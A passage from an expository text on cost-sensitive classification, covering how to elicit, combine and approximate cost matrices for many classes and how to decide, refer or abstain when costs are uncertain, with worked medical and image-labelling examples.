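In the same study, the overall average hid a disagreement between women and men. Women rated errors that fit a stereotype 0.25 points more harmful than errors that go against one, while men rated them 0.34 points less harmful. Averaged over all participants, the difference was close to zero. A matrix based on that average would treat wrongly labelling a woman or a man with "skirt" as equally bad, which neither group believed. Wang and colleagues also note that raising the threshold for a whole label, as Google did with "gun", cannot address harm that depends on who is in the picture.

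Some apparent disagreements about severity don't affect a classifier's decisions, because these depend only on the ratios between costs. In the crime survey, black respondents generally gave lower scores than white respondents, and victims of crime gave higher scores than other people. Parton and colleagues argue that the survey's method makes most such differences impossible to interpret. A group that gives lower scores to everything may just be using smaller numbers, which leaves the ratios unchanged. Older people, however, gave higher scores to large thefts in particular, which may change the ratios.

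The people who usually write a cost matrix also judge errors differently from the people affected by them. In Boone and colleagues' study, patients accepted more than three times as many false positives for each extra cancer found as professionals did. The researchers leave open whose numbers should count. Professionals know more about what follows a false positive, but patients are the ones who have the colonoscopies and the cancers. The patients were also older and had spent less time in education, so the gap may partly reflect how well each group understood the figures.

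### Combining several people's costs

Suppose that Ana thinks a false negative is ten times as bad as a false positive, and Ben thinks the two are equally bad. Their thresholds are 9% and 50%. The obvious compromise is to average their costs, but costs have no natural unit, so somebody first has to put both people's numbers on a common scale. There are several ways to do that:

| Common scale | Ana (FP, FN) | Ben (FP, FN) | Average (FP, FN) | Threshold |
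|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false positive costs 1 | 1, 10 | 1, 1 | 1, 5.5 | 15% |
| The two costs add up to 1 | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.30, 0.70 | 30% |
| A false negative costs 1 | 0.1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.55, 1 | 35% |

Ana and Ben have said the same thing in every row, yet a patient with a 20% chance of disease gets a positive result only in the top one. The reason is that the combined threshold is a weighted average of their own thresholds, t_A and t_B:

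combined threshold = (w_A · t_A + w_B · t_B) / (w_A + w_B),

where each person's weight w is the sum of that person's two costs. If a false positive costs 1, Ana's weight is 11 and Ben's is 2, so she has 85% of the say. If a false negative costs 1, their weights are 1.1 and 2, and her share falls to 35%. Whoever picks the unit decides whose view counts for more, probably without noticing.

A geometric mean avoids this. For two people, it is the square root of the product of their numbers. The square root of 10 × 1 is 3.16, which gives a threshold of 24% on all three scales. The geometric mean also works for larger matrices, because multiplying one person's costs by a constant multiplies every entry of the combined matrix by the same factor. Wolfgang and colleagues used geometric means for the crime scores. The method fails if anyone gives an error a cost of zero, since the combined cost is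 then zero too, and it cannot include people who refuse every exchange. Boone and colleagues used medians because medians can include these people.

An ordinary average is meaningful if costs are measured in a shared unit, but this requires some harm that is about equally bad for everyone. If a needless biopsy is as bad for Ana as for Ben, then a missed cancer is ten times as bad for her as for him, and the right compromise is 15%. If a missed cancer is equally bad for both, then a needless biopsy is ten times as bad for Ben as for Ana, and the right compromise is 35%. Their cost ratios cannot show which is true. Money is a convenient unit, but it gives more weight to people who can afford to pay. In the bowel-scan study, patients had roughly half the income of professionals but offered about twice as much for a scan that found more cancers, so the amounts probably understate how much more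 the patients cared.

Voting needs no common unit. Each person's matrix gives a label for the case, and the label with the most votes wins. With two classes and an odd number of voters, this is the same as using the median threshold. If a third person with a threshold of 33% joins Ana and Ben, the group labels a case positive when its probability of being positive is above 33%. For the ten participants in the breast-cancer user study, a majority would vote positive above about 14%, while averaging their costs gives a threshold between 9% and 17%, depending on the unit.

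With three labels, majority votes can form a cycle. One person may prefer "melanoma" to "carcinoma" to "mole", another "carcinoma" to "mole" to "melanoma", and a third "mole" to "melanoma" to "carcinoma". Each label then loses to another by two votes to one. Voting also ignores how strongly people feel. If the users of a photo app voted on whether to show the label "gorilla", most voters would never be at risk of being mislabelled with it.

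Deliberation can remove disagreements about facts, such as what follows a false alarm. The change of mind after the extra slides suggests that information can matter, but only people who had refused to set a limit saw those slides, and the slides described only the harms of false positives. A fair procedure would also have to describe missed cancers to the people who had set low limits. Views about values may change less. In the Wilson Center's follow-up study, a defence lawyer's reminder of Blackstone's maxim did not make mock jurors who leaned towards conviction more reluctant to convict.

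Different people's cost matrices don't always need to be combined. If patients bear the consequences of their own results, a clinic can use one classifier with a threshold of 9% for Ana and 50% for Ben. If everyone must share one rule, running each matrix separately still shows how much the disagreement matters, since Ana and Ben differ only over cases between 9% and 50%. Personal settings would not have helped Alciné's friend, however, because the person who chooses a photo app's settings is often not the person in the picture.

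## Filling a matrix with hundreds or thousands of classes

A cost matrix for 1,000 classes has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 entries for errors. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image classifiers, has 21,841 categories, which would need about 477 million. Someone who judged one error every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day, would need 347 days for the smaller matrix and more than 450 years for the larger one. Automatic tuning doesn't solve this. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a method for turning a trained classifier into readable rules, treats the cost as a setting to tune when there are two classes, but calls tuning a whole matrix intractable as the number of classes grows. Designers of large matrices therefore use a rule that fills in most entries from a few choices.

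### Groups and attributes

One such rule sorts the classes into groups and sets a cost for each pair of groups. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, split 1,000 ImageNet classes into 900 ordinary and 100 sensitive ones and gave errors these costs:

| Prediction | True class is ordinary | True class is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 200 |
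| Sensitive | 5 | 2 |

Sorting 1,000 classes into two groups reduces the number of costs to set from 999,000 to four, although somebody still has to put each class in a group. With g groups there are g² costs, so ten groups would need 100.

In a test by Hartnett and colleagues on 50,000 images, choosing the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one cut the average cost from 6.47 to 2.38. Accuracy fell from 68.3% to 61.2%, or about 3,500 more wrong labels. The expected-cost rule therefore works at this scale, but the test doesn't measure real harm, because the researchers describe their cost values as "mostly chosen arbitrarily" and shuffled the classes so that the sensitive ones had nothing in common.

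Costs like these can also select a label that is almost certainly wrong. Suppose a picture has a 97.5% chance of showing a teapot, an ordinary class, and the other 2.5% is spread evenly over the 100 sensitive classes. The label "teapot" has an expected cost of 0.025 × 200 = 5. Any sensitive label has an expected cost of about 0.975 × 5 + 0.025 × 2 = 4.92, so the system chooses a sensitive class with a probability of 0.025%. If the sensitive classes were cancers, it would be reasonable to raise an alarm at 2.5% but not to name a particular cancer. A separate row for "possible cancer" would avoid this.

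A designer can also calculate costs from the attributes of each class. *Cost-aware Feature Selection for IoT Device Classification* (Chakraborty, Divakaran and colleagues, 2020) identifies devices on a network, such as cameras and smart sockets, from the data they send. Getting the type of device wrong adds 2 to the cost of an error, and getting the brand wrong adds 1. These two numbers determine all 210 error entries in the matrix for 15 devices.

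Three pairs of devices in the study share both type and brand, so the formula assigns zero cost to confusing the devices in each pair. One pair, for example, is two models of D-Link camera. But the system is partly meant to let administrators block devices with a newly discovered flaw, and a flaw may affect only one of the two models. Adding a third number, for the model, would fix this. The formula also gives the same cost to mistaking a camera for a light bulb and a light bulb for a camera, although only the first error leaves a camera unnoticed.

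### Costs from a taxonomy

A taxonomy, which is a tree of categories within categories, can supply every cost in a matrix without anyone choosing a number. *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2010) takes its costs from WordNet, a database of word meanings developed for studying language, which also supplies ImageNet's categories. The cost of an error is the height of the smallest category that contains both the predicted and the true class, meaning the number of steps from that category down to its furthest member. Calling a sailboat an aircraft has a cost of 6, because the smallest category containing both is "craft", which has a height of 6. Calling it a catamaran has a cost of 0, because WordNet lists catamarans as a kind of sailboat.

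Deng and colleagues tested this on 10,184 categories. With every classifier they tried, choosing the label with the lowest expected cost gave a slightly lower average cost than ignoring the tree. In one case, the label for a picture of a whipsnake changed from "sundial", at a cost of 16, to "ribbon snake", at a cost of 3. They also point out that tuna appears in the tree twice, as a food and as a fish, and that the two entries are far apart, so confusing them has a high cost although most users would hardly care.

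A more serious limit is that costs based on height in the tree never move the prediction away from a class with a probability above 50%. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) prove this in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*. Suppose class i has probability p, class j is any other class, and h is the height of the smallest category that contains both. Every class outside that category is equally far from i and j, so it adds the same amount to the expected cost of predicting either. The classes inside it add at most h · (1 − p) to the expected cost of predicting i and at least h · p to that of predicting j, because i is at distance h from j. If p is above one half, predicting i therefore has the lower expected cost.

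Costs based on height can still change a decision when no class reaches 50%. If a picture has a 40% chance of showing a rose, 30% a bus and 30% a car, and the tree has heights of 1 for "vehicle" and 2 for "everything", then "rose" costs 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and "bus" costs 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.1, so "bus" is the better label. Replacing heights of 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 100 and 10,000 would still not change the decision when one class is above 50%, because the proof requires only that a larger category never costs less than a smaller one inside it. In the lesion example from the first section, the best label was a carcinoma with a probability of 15%, although a harmless mole had 80%. No tree can produce that decision, so taxonomies are unsuitable wherever a small chance of something terrible should determine the label.

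### Training on a taxonomy

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, noticed that image classifiers had become far more accurate over the years, while the mistakes they still made were about as severe as before, measured by height. They tried two ways of building the tree into training. One tells the network that each training picture belongs partly to related classes. The other penalises errors near the top of the tree more than errors near the bottom, and its strongest reported setting gave these results on 608 ImageNet classes:

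| | Ordinary training | Training with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| Average height per wrong label | 6.97 | 6.58 |
| Average height over all images | 2.20 | 2.45 |

The average mistake became milder, but the network made more mistakes and the total cost rose. Keeping all the old mistakes and adding new ones with an average height of 4.4 would give the same figures. Karthik and colleagues examined the distribution of mistakes and found that this is largely what happened. Severe mistakes stayed about as common, and extra mild ones pulled the average down.

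*Hier-COS* (2025) argues that the average over all images is also misleading, because it mainly rewards accuracy. This would not be a problem if the heights were real costs, since the total harm is the sum over all cases. But the criticism does suggest that heights add little to a plain count of errors. The organisers of ImageNet's yearly contest had already found that both measures ranked the entries in the same order, and then stopped using the tree.

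Wu, Tygert and LeCun (2017) had earlier reported mixed results with text in *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically*. They arranged the classes in a tree and gave a wrong label a cost of 1 if even the broadest category was wrong, 1/2 if only that category was right, 1/4 if the next one down was also right, and so on. Training on a version of this cost reduced the share of news articles given exactly the right label from 80% to 53%. For descriptions of fish, with one training example per class, the share placed in the right broad group rose from 38% to 60%, but the share given exactly the right label fell from 6.5% to 1.4%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the tree is more useful for scoring a classifier than for training one.

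Karthik and colleagues instead train the network normally and apply the costs afterwards, as Elkan recommends. This hardly changes the top label, as expected from their proof, but it greatly improves the order of a list of five or twenty suggestions. It also leaves the probabilities unchanged. One network trained with partial labels had an average gap of 57 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 1.6 for ordinary training. When they shuffled the tree so that it no longer matched what things look like, applying the costs afterwards still worked better than training on them, which matters for anyone whose costs have little to do with appearance.

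Researchers still use taxonomies to measure how severe errors are. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) uses the tree to improve the written descriptions from which an image classifier recognises each class, and reports fewer severe mistakes than rival methods on four of five datasets. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) puts a weight on each link in the tree, so that a designer can penalise crossing some boundaries more than others. If every category splits into at least two, a tree with 1,000 classes has at most 1,998 links, which is far fewer than the 999,000 error costs in the full matrix but still too many to set carefully.

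### Similar classes that are dangerous to confuse

Costs based on a taxonomy are low for confusions between similar classes, even when those confusions are dangerous. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a test of image models, measures the severity of an error by how many ranks one has to climb from the true answer to reach a group that also contains the prediction. The death cap, which causes most deaths from mushroom poisoning, belongs to the same genus as Caesar's mushroom, a delicacy, so mistaking a death cap for a Caesar's mushroom would score 1, the mildest possible error. Mistaking it for a mouse would score much higher, even though that error would not lead anyone to eat it.

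Closeness in a drug classification can also be a poor guide to harm. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) bases severity on a standard classification, in which two drugs are close if they share a narrow category. Suppose a patient is allergic to penicillin and should receive azithromycin. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, but recommending it counts as a milder error than recommending a vitamin tablet, because amoxicillin and azithromycin are both antibiotics.

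Deng and colleagues found that their programs more often confused similar categories, meaning those close together in WordNet. Costs based on distance in such a tree are therefore lowest for the most frequent errors, where a wrong cost does the most damage.

The Google Photos error shows how much the costs depend on the choice of tree. WordNet puts "person" directly under "organism", while "gorilla" is many levels down, among the animals. The smallest category that contains both is "organism", which also includes plants, so calling a person a gorilla has the same cost as calling them a goldfish or a daisy. Calling them a statue has a higher cost, because a statue isn't an organism. WordNet also has a separate entry for human beings as a species, under the primates, and using that entry would give "gorilla" a lower cost than "goldfish". A tree based on biological taxonomy would make the cost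 lower still, because it puts humans and gorillas in the same family.

Wu and colleagues built a tree for encyclopedia articles that separates people from animals and plants at the top level. It assigns the highest possible cost to calling a person an animal, but assigns the same cost to calling a person a village. None of these trees gives "gorilla" a special cost, because a taxonomy has no information about which labels are insulting. A designer can use the tree's costs for most entries and set the exceptions by hand, but only if she knows which entries those are.

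### Reviewing errors one at a time

Another way to find the exceptions is to look at the errors a classifier has made. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) for one of the best image classifiers of the time, which had made 676 apparent mistakes on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. A panel of five reviewed the mistakes and discussed the new cases on which they disagreed, which helped because one member sometimes noticed evidence the others had missed. Nearly half of the apparent mistakes turned out to be correct answers or to have an unclear or faulty official label.

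The panel sorted the remaining 380 or so mistakes by severity. A mistake was major if a person who understands the classes would find it obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle, and minor if it was subtler, such as confusing two breeds of large white dog. About 40% were major. The panel also sorted the mistakes by type, and the types only partly matched WordNet. Confusions of similar things made up 81% of the mistakes between classes with the same parent category, but also 54% of those between classes three levels apart. The panel even considered a goblet and a vase similar, though they are four levels apart.

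The panel made only a few hundred judgements, but these covered at most 0.04% of the 1,000-class matrix. Most pairs of classes appeared only once or twice, so the next classifier makes different errors. When Vasudevan and colleagues checked a second model, they had to review 198 new predictions.

Two levels of severity also don't specify the most important number, which is how much worse a major mistake is than a minor one. The researchers imagine one model that gets 40 of 68 difficult pictures right and makes only minor mistakes, and another that gets 55 right and makes only major ones. They suggest the first might be better for some uses. The first makes 28 minor mistakes and the second makes 13 major ones, so the first is better only if a major mistake is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a minor one.

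"Major" also refers to how obvious a mistake is rather than how much harm it does. Calling dough a jigsaw puzzle is absurd but harmless. Calling a death cap edible would be rated minor if people found it hard to tell from an edible mushroom, although that is when somebody might eat it. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect the panel's own view of the world. Their method is good for finding errors nobody thought of, but someone still has to consider what each error would do to the people affected.

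### Votes, cut-offs and confidence

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, take costs from information that many datasets already contain. They work with two classes and give each case its own cost, so the number of costs grows with the cases, but a formula supplies all of them. If several people have labelled a case, the cost of getting it wrong is the size of

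log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)).

A comment that ten out of ten people consider toxic has a cost of 2.40. If they split six to four, the cost is 0.34, and if they split evenly, it is 0. For a label that depends on a measurement, such as high blood pressure, the cost is the distance from the cut-off. If one person rates a case on a confidence scale, the cost is the distance from the middle of the scale.

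Kang and Mussmann then calculate the normalised excess cost (NEC):

NEC = total cost of the wrongly labelled cases / total cost of all cases.

If every case has the same cost, the NEC equals the error rate. Suppose 80 comments have unanimous votes and 20 have six-to-four splits, and a classifier gets one unanimous comment and four split ones wrong. Its error rate is 5%, but its NEC is (2.40 + 4 × 0.34) / 198.6 = 1.9%. Kang and Mussmann found similar figures on 1.8 million real online comments, as the table shows. The last column gives the result of training that emphasized high-cost cases.

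| Task | Source of the costs | Error rate | NEC | NEC after training with costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Votes | 5.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys | Votes | 6.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | Language model's confidence | 11.7% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| High blood pressure | Distance from cut-off | 21.7% | 14.8% | 14.5% |

Training with the costs helped with the turkeys, hurt with the plants and otherwise made little difference. Other training methods were no more consistent. Kang and Mussmann suggest that such training helps only when the classifier can predict how costly a case is. The NEC ranked classifiers in almost the same order as the error rate, so it rarely changes which one looks best. Its value also depends on the formula used to turn votes into costs. A different formula gives 0.9% for the toxic comments instead of 1.8%.

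The main problem is that these costs measure how clear a case is rather than how much harm an error would do. If ten dermatologists split evenly over whether a lesion is a melanoma, this rule assigns a cost of zero to missing it. Treating the share of yes votes, p, as a probability gives "yes" an expected cost of 1 − p and "no" an expected cost of p under equal-cost loss. The difference between them is the vote margin, so a cost based on that margin is equal-cost loss applied to uncertain labels. With the first section's costs of 100 for a missed melanoma and 4 for a false alarm, the difference for the evenly split lesion is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 4 = 48 instead of 0.

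Distance from a cut-off is a more plausible measure of harm, since very high blood pressure is more dangerous than slightly high blood pressure. But with a cut-off of 130, it assigns the same cost, 40, to missing a patient at 170 and to wrongly diagnosing a patient at 90.

Kang and Mussmann warn that annotators may agree because they share a bias, and that cases may look ambiguous because they affect groups with few members among the annotators. If only two of ten annotators recognise a coded insult, the official label is "not toxic". A program that correctly flags the comment is then given a cost of 1.10, over three times the cost of an error on a six-to-four split.

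### Language models as judges of severity

A language model could answer 999,000 questions about severity at little expense, but the evidence so far gives little reason to trust the answers. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) asked people and models to score descriptions of pictures that contained deliberate errors, from 0 to 100. These are the estimated average scores when the picture was shown, with lower scores for worse errors:

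| Error in the description | People | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Type of clothing | 53 | 59 | 35 |
| Colour of clothing | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |

Like people, both models rated a wrong gender as the worst of these errors. But people rated a wrong colour much worse than a wrong age, while GPT-4o's ratings of the two did not clearly differ. GPT-4o's scores for wrong ages also rose by 32 points when it had no picture, while people's scores barely changed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

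Kang and Mussmann compared costs based on a language model's confidence with costs based on human votes. The correlation was 0.09 for 500 online comments and 0.25 for 300 pictures of turkeys, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The model was better at choosing labels, which matched people's labels for 73% of the comments and 68% of the pictures. Kang and Mussmann recommend using human votes wherever they exist.

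Models may also avoid the ends of a scale, where accuracy matters most in a cost matrix. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) had models score drawings from a clinical test from 0 to 5. Of 100 drawings that deserved a 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that score to three. GPT-5 gave it to 22, and to 52 after being shown some scored examples. The models were scoring drawings, not errors, but a model with the same habit would score catastrophic errors too low.

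Having several models vote removes some random mistakes, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, which a vote would not remove. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a vote of three recent models to decide whether errors in translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, were minor or major.

A more modest use would be to have a model search for exceptions. A designer could ask it whether each of 1,000 labels would be insulting on a photo of a person, which takes 1,000 questions instead of 999,000. People from the groups concerned could then judge the labels it flags and suggest others, and the designer would overwrite those entries in the matrix. Any insulting label that both the model and the people missed would keep the cost set by the general rule.

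## Deciding with costs that remain uncertain

None of these methods gives exact costs, but the classifier still has to label each new photograph. The designer can limit the harm from wrong cost entries by choosing when to apply the costs and how to handle an entry that could be either 10 or 30.

### Costs in training or afterwards

Elkan advised training a classifier on the data as they are and applying the costs to its probabilities afterwards, because costs in training make little difference. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that they can do harm. The researchers built classifiers that had to treat one class as 99 times as important as any other. In one version, the network learned with these weights, so a training picture from the important class counted 99 times as much. In the other, it learned without weights and the researchers adjusted its probabilities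 afterwards. If q_y is the probability of class y and w_y is its weight, the adjusted value is

w_y · q_y / Σ_z w_z · q_z.

They trained each version five times, on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. They scored both versions by the weighted loss (lower is better), which penalises a low value for the true class and counts the important class 99 times.

| Important class | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
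|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-rays) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung (X-rays) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart (X-rays) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (X-rays) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Training with the weights therefore gave worse results on the measure it was meant to minimise. For every class except infiltration, the worst run without weights beat the best run with them.

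Autor and colleagues explain this by saying that a network has to learn to tell the classes apart and also to choose an answer from what it has learned. Weights correct the choice but reduce the benefit of learning to tell the classes apart. With two classes and a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the ideal output is 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99.9% for one with a 90% chance, so learning to distinguish the two reduces the loss only a little. If the weights are scaled to average 1, making a probability near 50% slightly more accurate reduces the loss by only 4% as much as in ordinary training.

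This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A cost ratio of 99 puts the decision threshold at 1%. At that probability, the incentive to learn distinctions is as strong as in ordinary training, and below it the incentive is up to twice as strong. The weights therefore mainly weaken the incentive to learn distinctions that would not change a decision. Perhaps a network has to learn the easy distinctions before the hard ones, but the experiments do not test this.

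The decisions also improved less than the probabilities. Applying the weights after training raised the value of the decisions by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for collapsed lungs, but made almost no difference for cats and none for enlarged hearts or infiltration. The study tested only weights for whole classes, which give every error in a column the same cost, so it provides little evidence about training with a full matrix. Kang and Mussmann's mixed results from training with costs also suggest that the effect varies between tasks. But leaving the weights out altogether was worse than training with them, so a designer who trains without costs needs to apply them afterwards.

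Even where the results are equal, applying costs after training lets a hospital revise the costs without retraining the classifier. This works only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated near the new threshold, which is hard to check when the threshold is low. If 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 1% and ten turn out to be ill, the true rate could still be from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

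A designer who inherits a network trained with class weights can usually undo them by dividing each output by its class's weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With a weight of 99 for pneumonia, an output of 50% becomes 1%. If she applied a 1% threshold directly to the weighted outputs, she would count the costs twice and flag every patient with a risk above about one in 10,000.

### Averaging, caution and asking first

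The skin lesion in the first section had probabilities of 0.05 for melanoma (M), 0.15 for basal cell carcinoma (B) and 0.80 for a benign mole (N). The cost of calling a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma, c(B,M), was 20. Suppose the clinic now thinks this cost is equally likely to be 10 or 30. The table gives the expected cost of each policy. It omits the label N, which has an expected cost of 6.5 at either value.

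| Policy | If c(B,M) is 10 | If c(B,M) is 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label M | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Label B | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Find out c(B,M), then label | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Refer to a specialist at a cost of 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A clinic that minimises the average cost chooses B, as it would if it were certain that the entry was 20. If it wants to guard against the worst case, it chooses M, which never costs more than 3.5, while B could cost 3.9. If it can find out the true value first, it chooses B when the value is 10 and M when it is 30. In general,

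value of asking = lowest average cost without asking − average of the lowest costs after asking.

Here that is 3.4 − 3.2 = 0.2 per lesion. This may not justify interrupting a dermatologist for one patient, but the answer applies to every similar lesion, so for 10,000 of them it is worth 2,000, as much as avoiding 20 missed melanomas. The answer is worth nothing for a lesion that is almost certainly a mole, because the label is N whatever the dermatologist says.

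The benefit of asking the dermatologist falls from 0.2 to 0.1 if she picks the right value 80% of the time. At 60% or below, it disappears, because even the answer "30" would leave the average too low to make M the better choice. People's severity ratios vary so much between surveys that a designer should not assume the full 0.2.

Referral beats all the other policies in the table. When referral is available, finding out c(B,M) before deciding is worth only 0.05, because the clinic would choose B at a cost of 2.9 if c(B,M) is 10 and refer the patient at a cost of 3 if it is 30.

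### Russell's "don't know"

Russell's alternative to fixed costs, described in the first section, is a classifier that asks people about the costs and declines to label some pictures. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), Russell specifies that the classifier should start with a structured probability distribution over cost matrices.

Uncertainty about the costs does not by itself justify a "don't know". Expected cost is linear in the entries of the matrix, so averaging it over many possible matrices gives

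Σ_y p(y|x) · (average of c(k,y)).

This is the expected cost under a single matrix whose entries are the average costs. A system that uses that fixed matrix chooses the same label for every picture as one whose costs are uncertain but have the same averages. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, accepts this for uncertainty that nobody can resolve, but points out that it no longer holds when the system can gather more evidence about what people want. A reason to decline to label must therefore come from an alternative to labelling with a low expected cost, a chance to ask people, or a wish to avoid the worst case.

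A photo app can leave a picture unlabelled with little harm. In the first section's example, leaving a real gorilla unlabelled costs b and calling a person a gorilla costs C. If C is large enough, the app should withhold the label from many pictures even when the costs are certain.

A distribution over costs still helps if a designer would otherwise enter her best guess, because a small chance of a very high cost can account for most of the average. Suppose she thinks C is probably a thousand times b, but sees a 1% chance that it is a million times b. The average is about 11,000 times b, so the app should withhold the label if the chance that the picture shows a person is above one in 11,000, instead of one in 1,000.

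The average also depends on which cost the designer holds fixed, as it did when Ana and Ben combined their costs. If C is equally likely to be a thousand or a million times b, fixing b makes C average about 500,000 times b, and the limit is one in 500,000. If she fixes C, b averages about 1/2,000 of C, and the limit is one in 2,000. She has to decide which harm she understands well enough to use as the unit.

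The most distinctive part of Russell's plan is that the system can ask questions. An app can withhold a doubtful label, ask about it and show it later, so it loses little by waiting. However, it cannot ask about all 999,000 entries in the cost matrix, so each answer has to inform many entries. The slides do not specify how, but the groups from the previous section could be used for this. For example, an answer about calling a person a gorilla could also raise the estimated costs of calling a person a chimpanzee or a monkey.

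*Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification*, by Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, presents COAL, an algorithm that selects which label costs to request. For each new case, COAL estimates the possible costs of every label, using formulas that fit earlier answers well, and then requests costs only for labels that could still have the lowest cost. In the lesion example, it would request costs for B and possibly M, but not N. In the worst case, COAL needs almost as many answers as a program that requests every cost. It also needs someone who can state the cost of a label for a particular case, which is the kind of number people find hardest to give.

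### Guarding against several matrices at once

A designer may have several complete cost matrices, for instance one from each expert, without knowing how likely each is to be right. Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, look for the classifier whose worst-case total cost across these matrices is lowest.

This example reuses the 3,200 patients from the section on comparing classifiers, half of whom have cancer. Expert A puts the cost of a miss at 9 and the cost of a false alarm at 1, while Expert B puts both at 4. The table shows the total cost at four decision thresholds.

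| Threshold | Total by A's costs | Total by B's costs | Higher total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (best for A) | 1,440 | 5,248 | 5,248 | 3,344 |
| 28% (best on average) | 1,946 | 3,832 | 3,832 | 2,889 |
| 44% (minimax) | 3,252 | 3,252 | 3,252 | 3,252 |
| 50% (best for B) | 4,000 | 3,200 | 4,000 | 3,600 |

The minimax threshold is where the two totals are equal. Any lower threshold would raise the total under B's costs, and any higher one would raise the total under A's.

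Wang and Tang prove that a designer with many matrices never has to balance more than two of them at a time. As the threshold moves, the total cost under each matrix falls to a minimum and then rises. The minimax threshold is therefore either at the minimum for one matrix or where one total is rising and another is falling. With ten matrices, the designer solves the problem for each matrix and each of the 45 pairs, then picks the solution with the lowest worst-case total cost across all ten. She can first delete any matrix whose costs are all equal to or lower than those of another. In the lesion example, this removes the matrix with 10, so the worst-case rule uses 30. The proof covers only two classes, and Wang and Tang call their experiments on ten datasets preliminary.

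The worst-case rule requires all the matrices to use the same unit. If Expert B had written 1 and 1 instead of 4 and 4, he would have expressed the same view of the two errors, but neither cost would exceed A's cost for the same error, so the designer would delete his matrix and set the threshold at 10%. Wang and Tang raise this objection to an earlier method by Liu and Zhou, which fixes the cost of one error at 1 and gives a range for the other. Rescaling each expert's matrix to fit that form makes the totals impossible to compare.

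The worst-case rule also ignores how likely each matrix is. If the clinic thought c(B,M) had only a 1% chance of being 30, B would cost 2.91 on average, but under this rule the clinic would still choose M at 3.5. A less extreme rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is the extra cost of deciding with the wrong matrix. M costs 0.6 more than B if the entry is 10, and B costs 0.4 more than M if it is 30, so the clinic would choose B.

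If a designer cannot set an upper limit on the cost of an error, the worst-case rule forbids any label that risks that error. Google's block on the label "gorilla" resembles such a decision. The block is tolerable because people rarely need that label, but a clinic that set no limit on the cost of missing a melanoma would have to label every mole a melanoma.

### When to refer a case

A system with a referral option can first find the label with the lowest expected cost, then refer the case if that cost is higher than the cost of a referral. In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to Chow's 1957 work on programs that read printed characters. When all errors have the same cost, the system refers the cases in which it is least confident.

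When costs are unequal, low confidence is a poor guide to which cases need a specialist. The lesion in the example has an 80% chance of being a mole, but its best label has an expected cost of 3.4, so the clinic should refer it at a cost of 3. Another lesion might have a 60% chance of being a mole and a 40% chance of being a basal cell carcinoma. The classifier is less confident about this lesion, but the label B has an expected cost of only 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the clinic should not refer it. A program that refers the least confident cases first would refer the second lesion before the first.

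The cost of a referral is also uncertain and may vary with the true class. A flat cost of 3 assumes that the specialist makes no serious mistakes. If she calls one in twenty melanomas benign, and each such mistake costs 100, the melanoma entry in the referral row rises from 3 to 8 and the expected cost for this lesion rises to 3.25. Referral is then still better than labelling the lesion B immediately, but slightly worse than finding out c(B,M) first.

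### Scores averaged over many referral costs

The developer of a classifier often doesn't know what a referral will cost its users. A small clinic may have to send patients to another city, while a large hospital has a specialist on site. Ranking classifiers by accuracy does not avoid the problem, because it also implies a particular cost, as *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* points out.

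Estienne and colleagues instead average the cost of using a classifier over a range of referral costs. They assume that each user refers a case when the case's stated expected cost is above that user's referral cost, γ. They weight each γ in proportion to γ^(n−1), where the evaluator chooses n. With n = 1, all referral costs count equally. With n = 0, every tenfold range counts equally, so 0.001 to 0.01 has as much weight as 0.01 to 0.1. For large n, the score approaches the plain error rate.

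If every wrong label costs 1 and there are many classes, a label with confidence q has these costs:

| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | (1 − q)² | 1 + q² |
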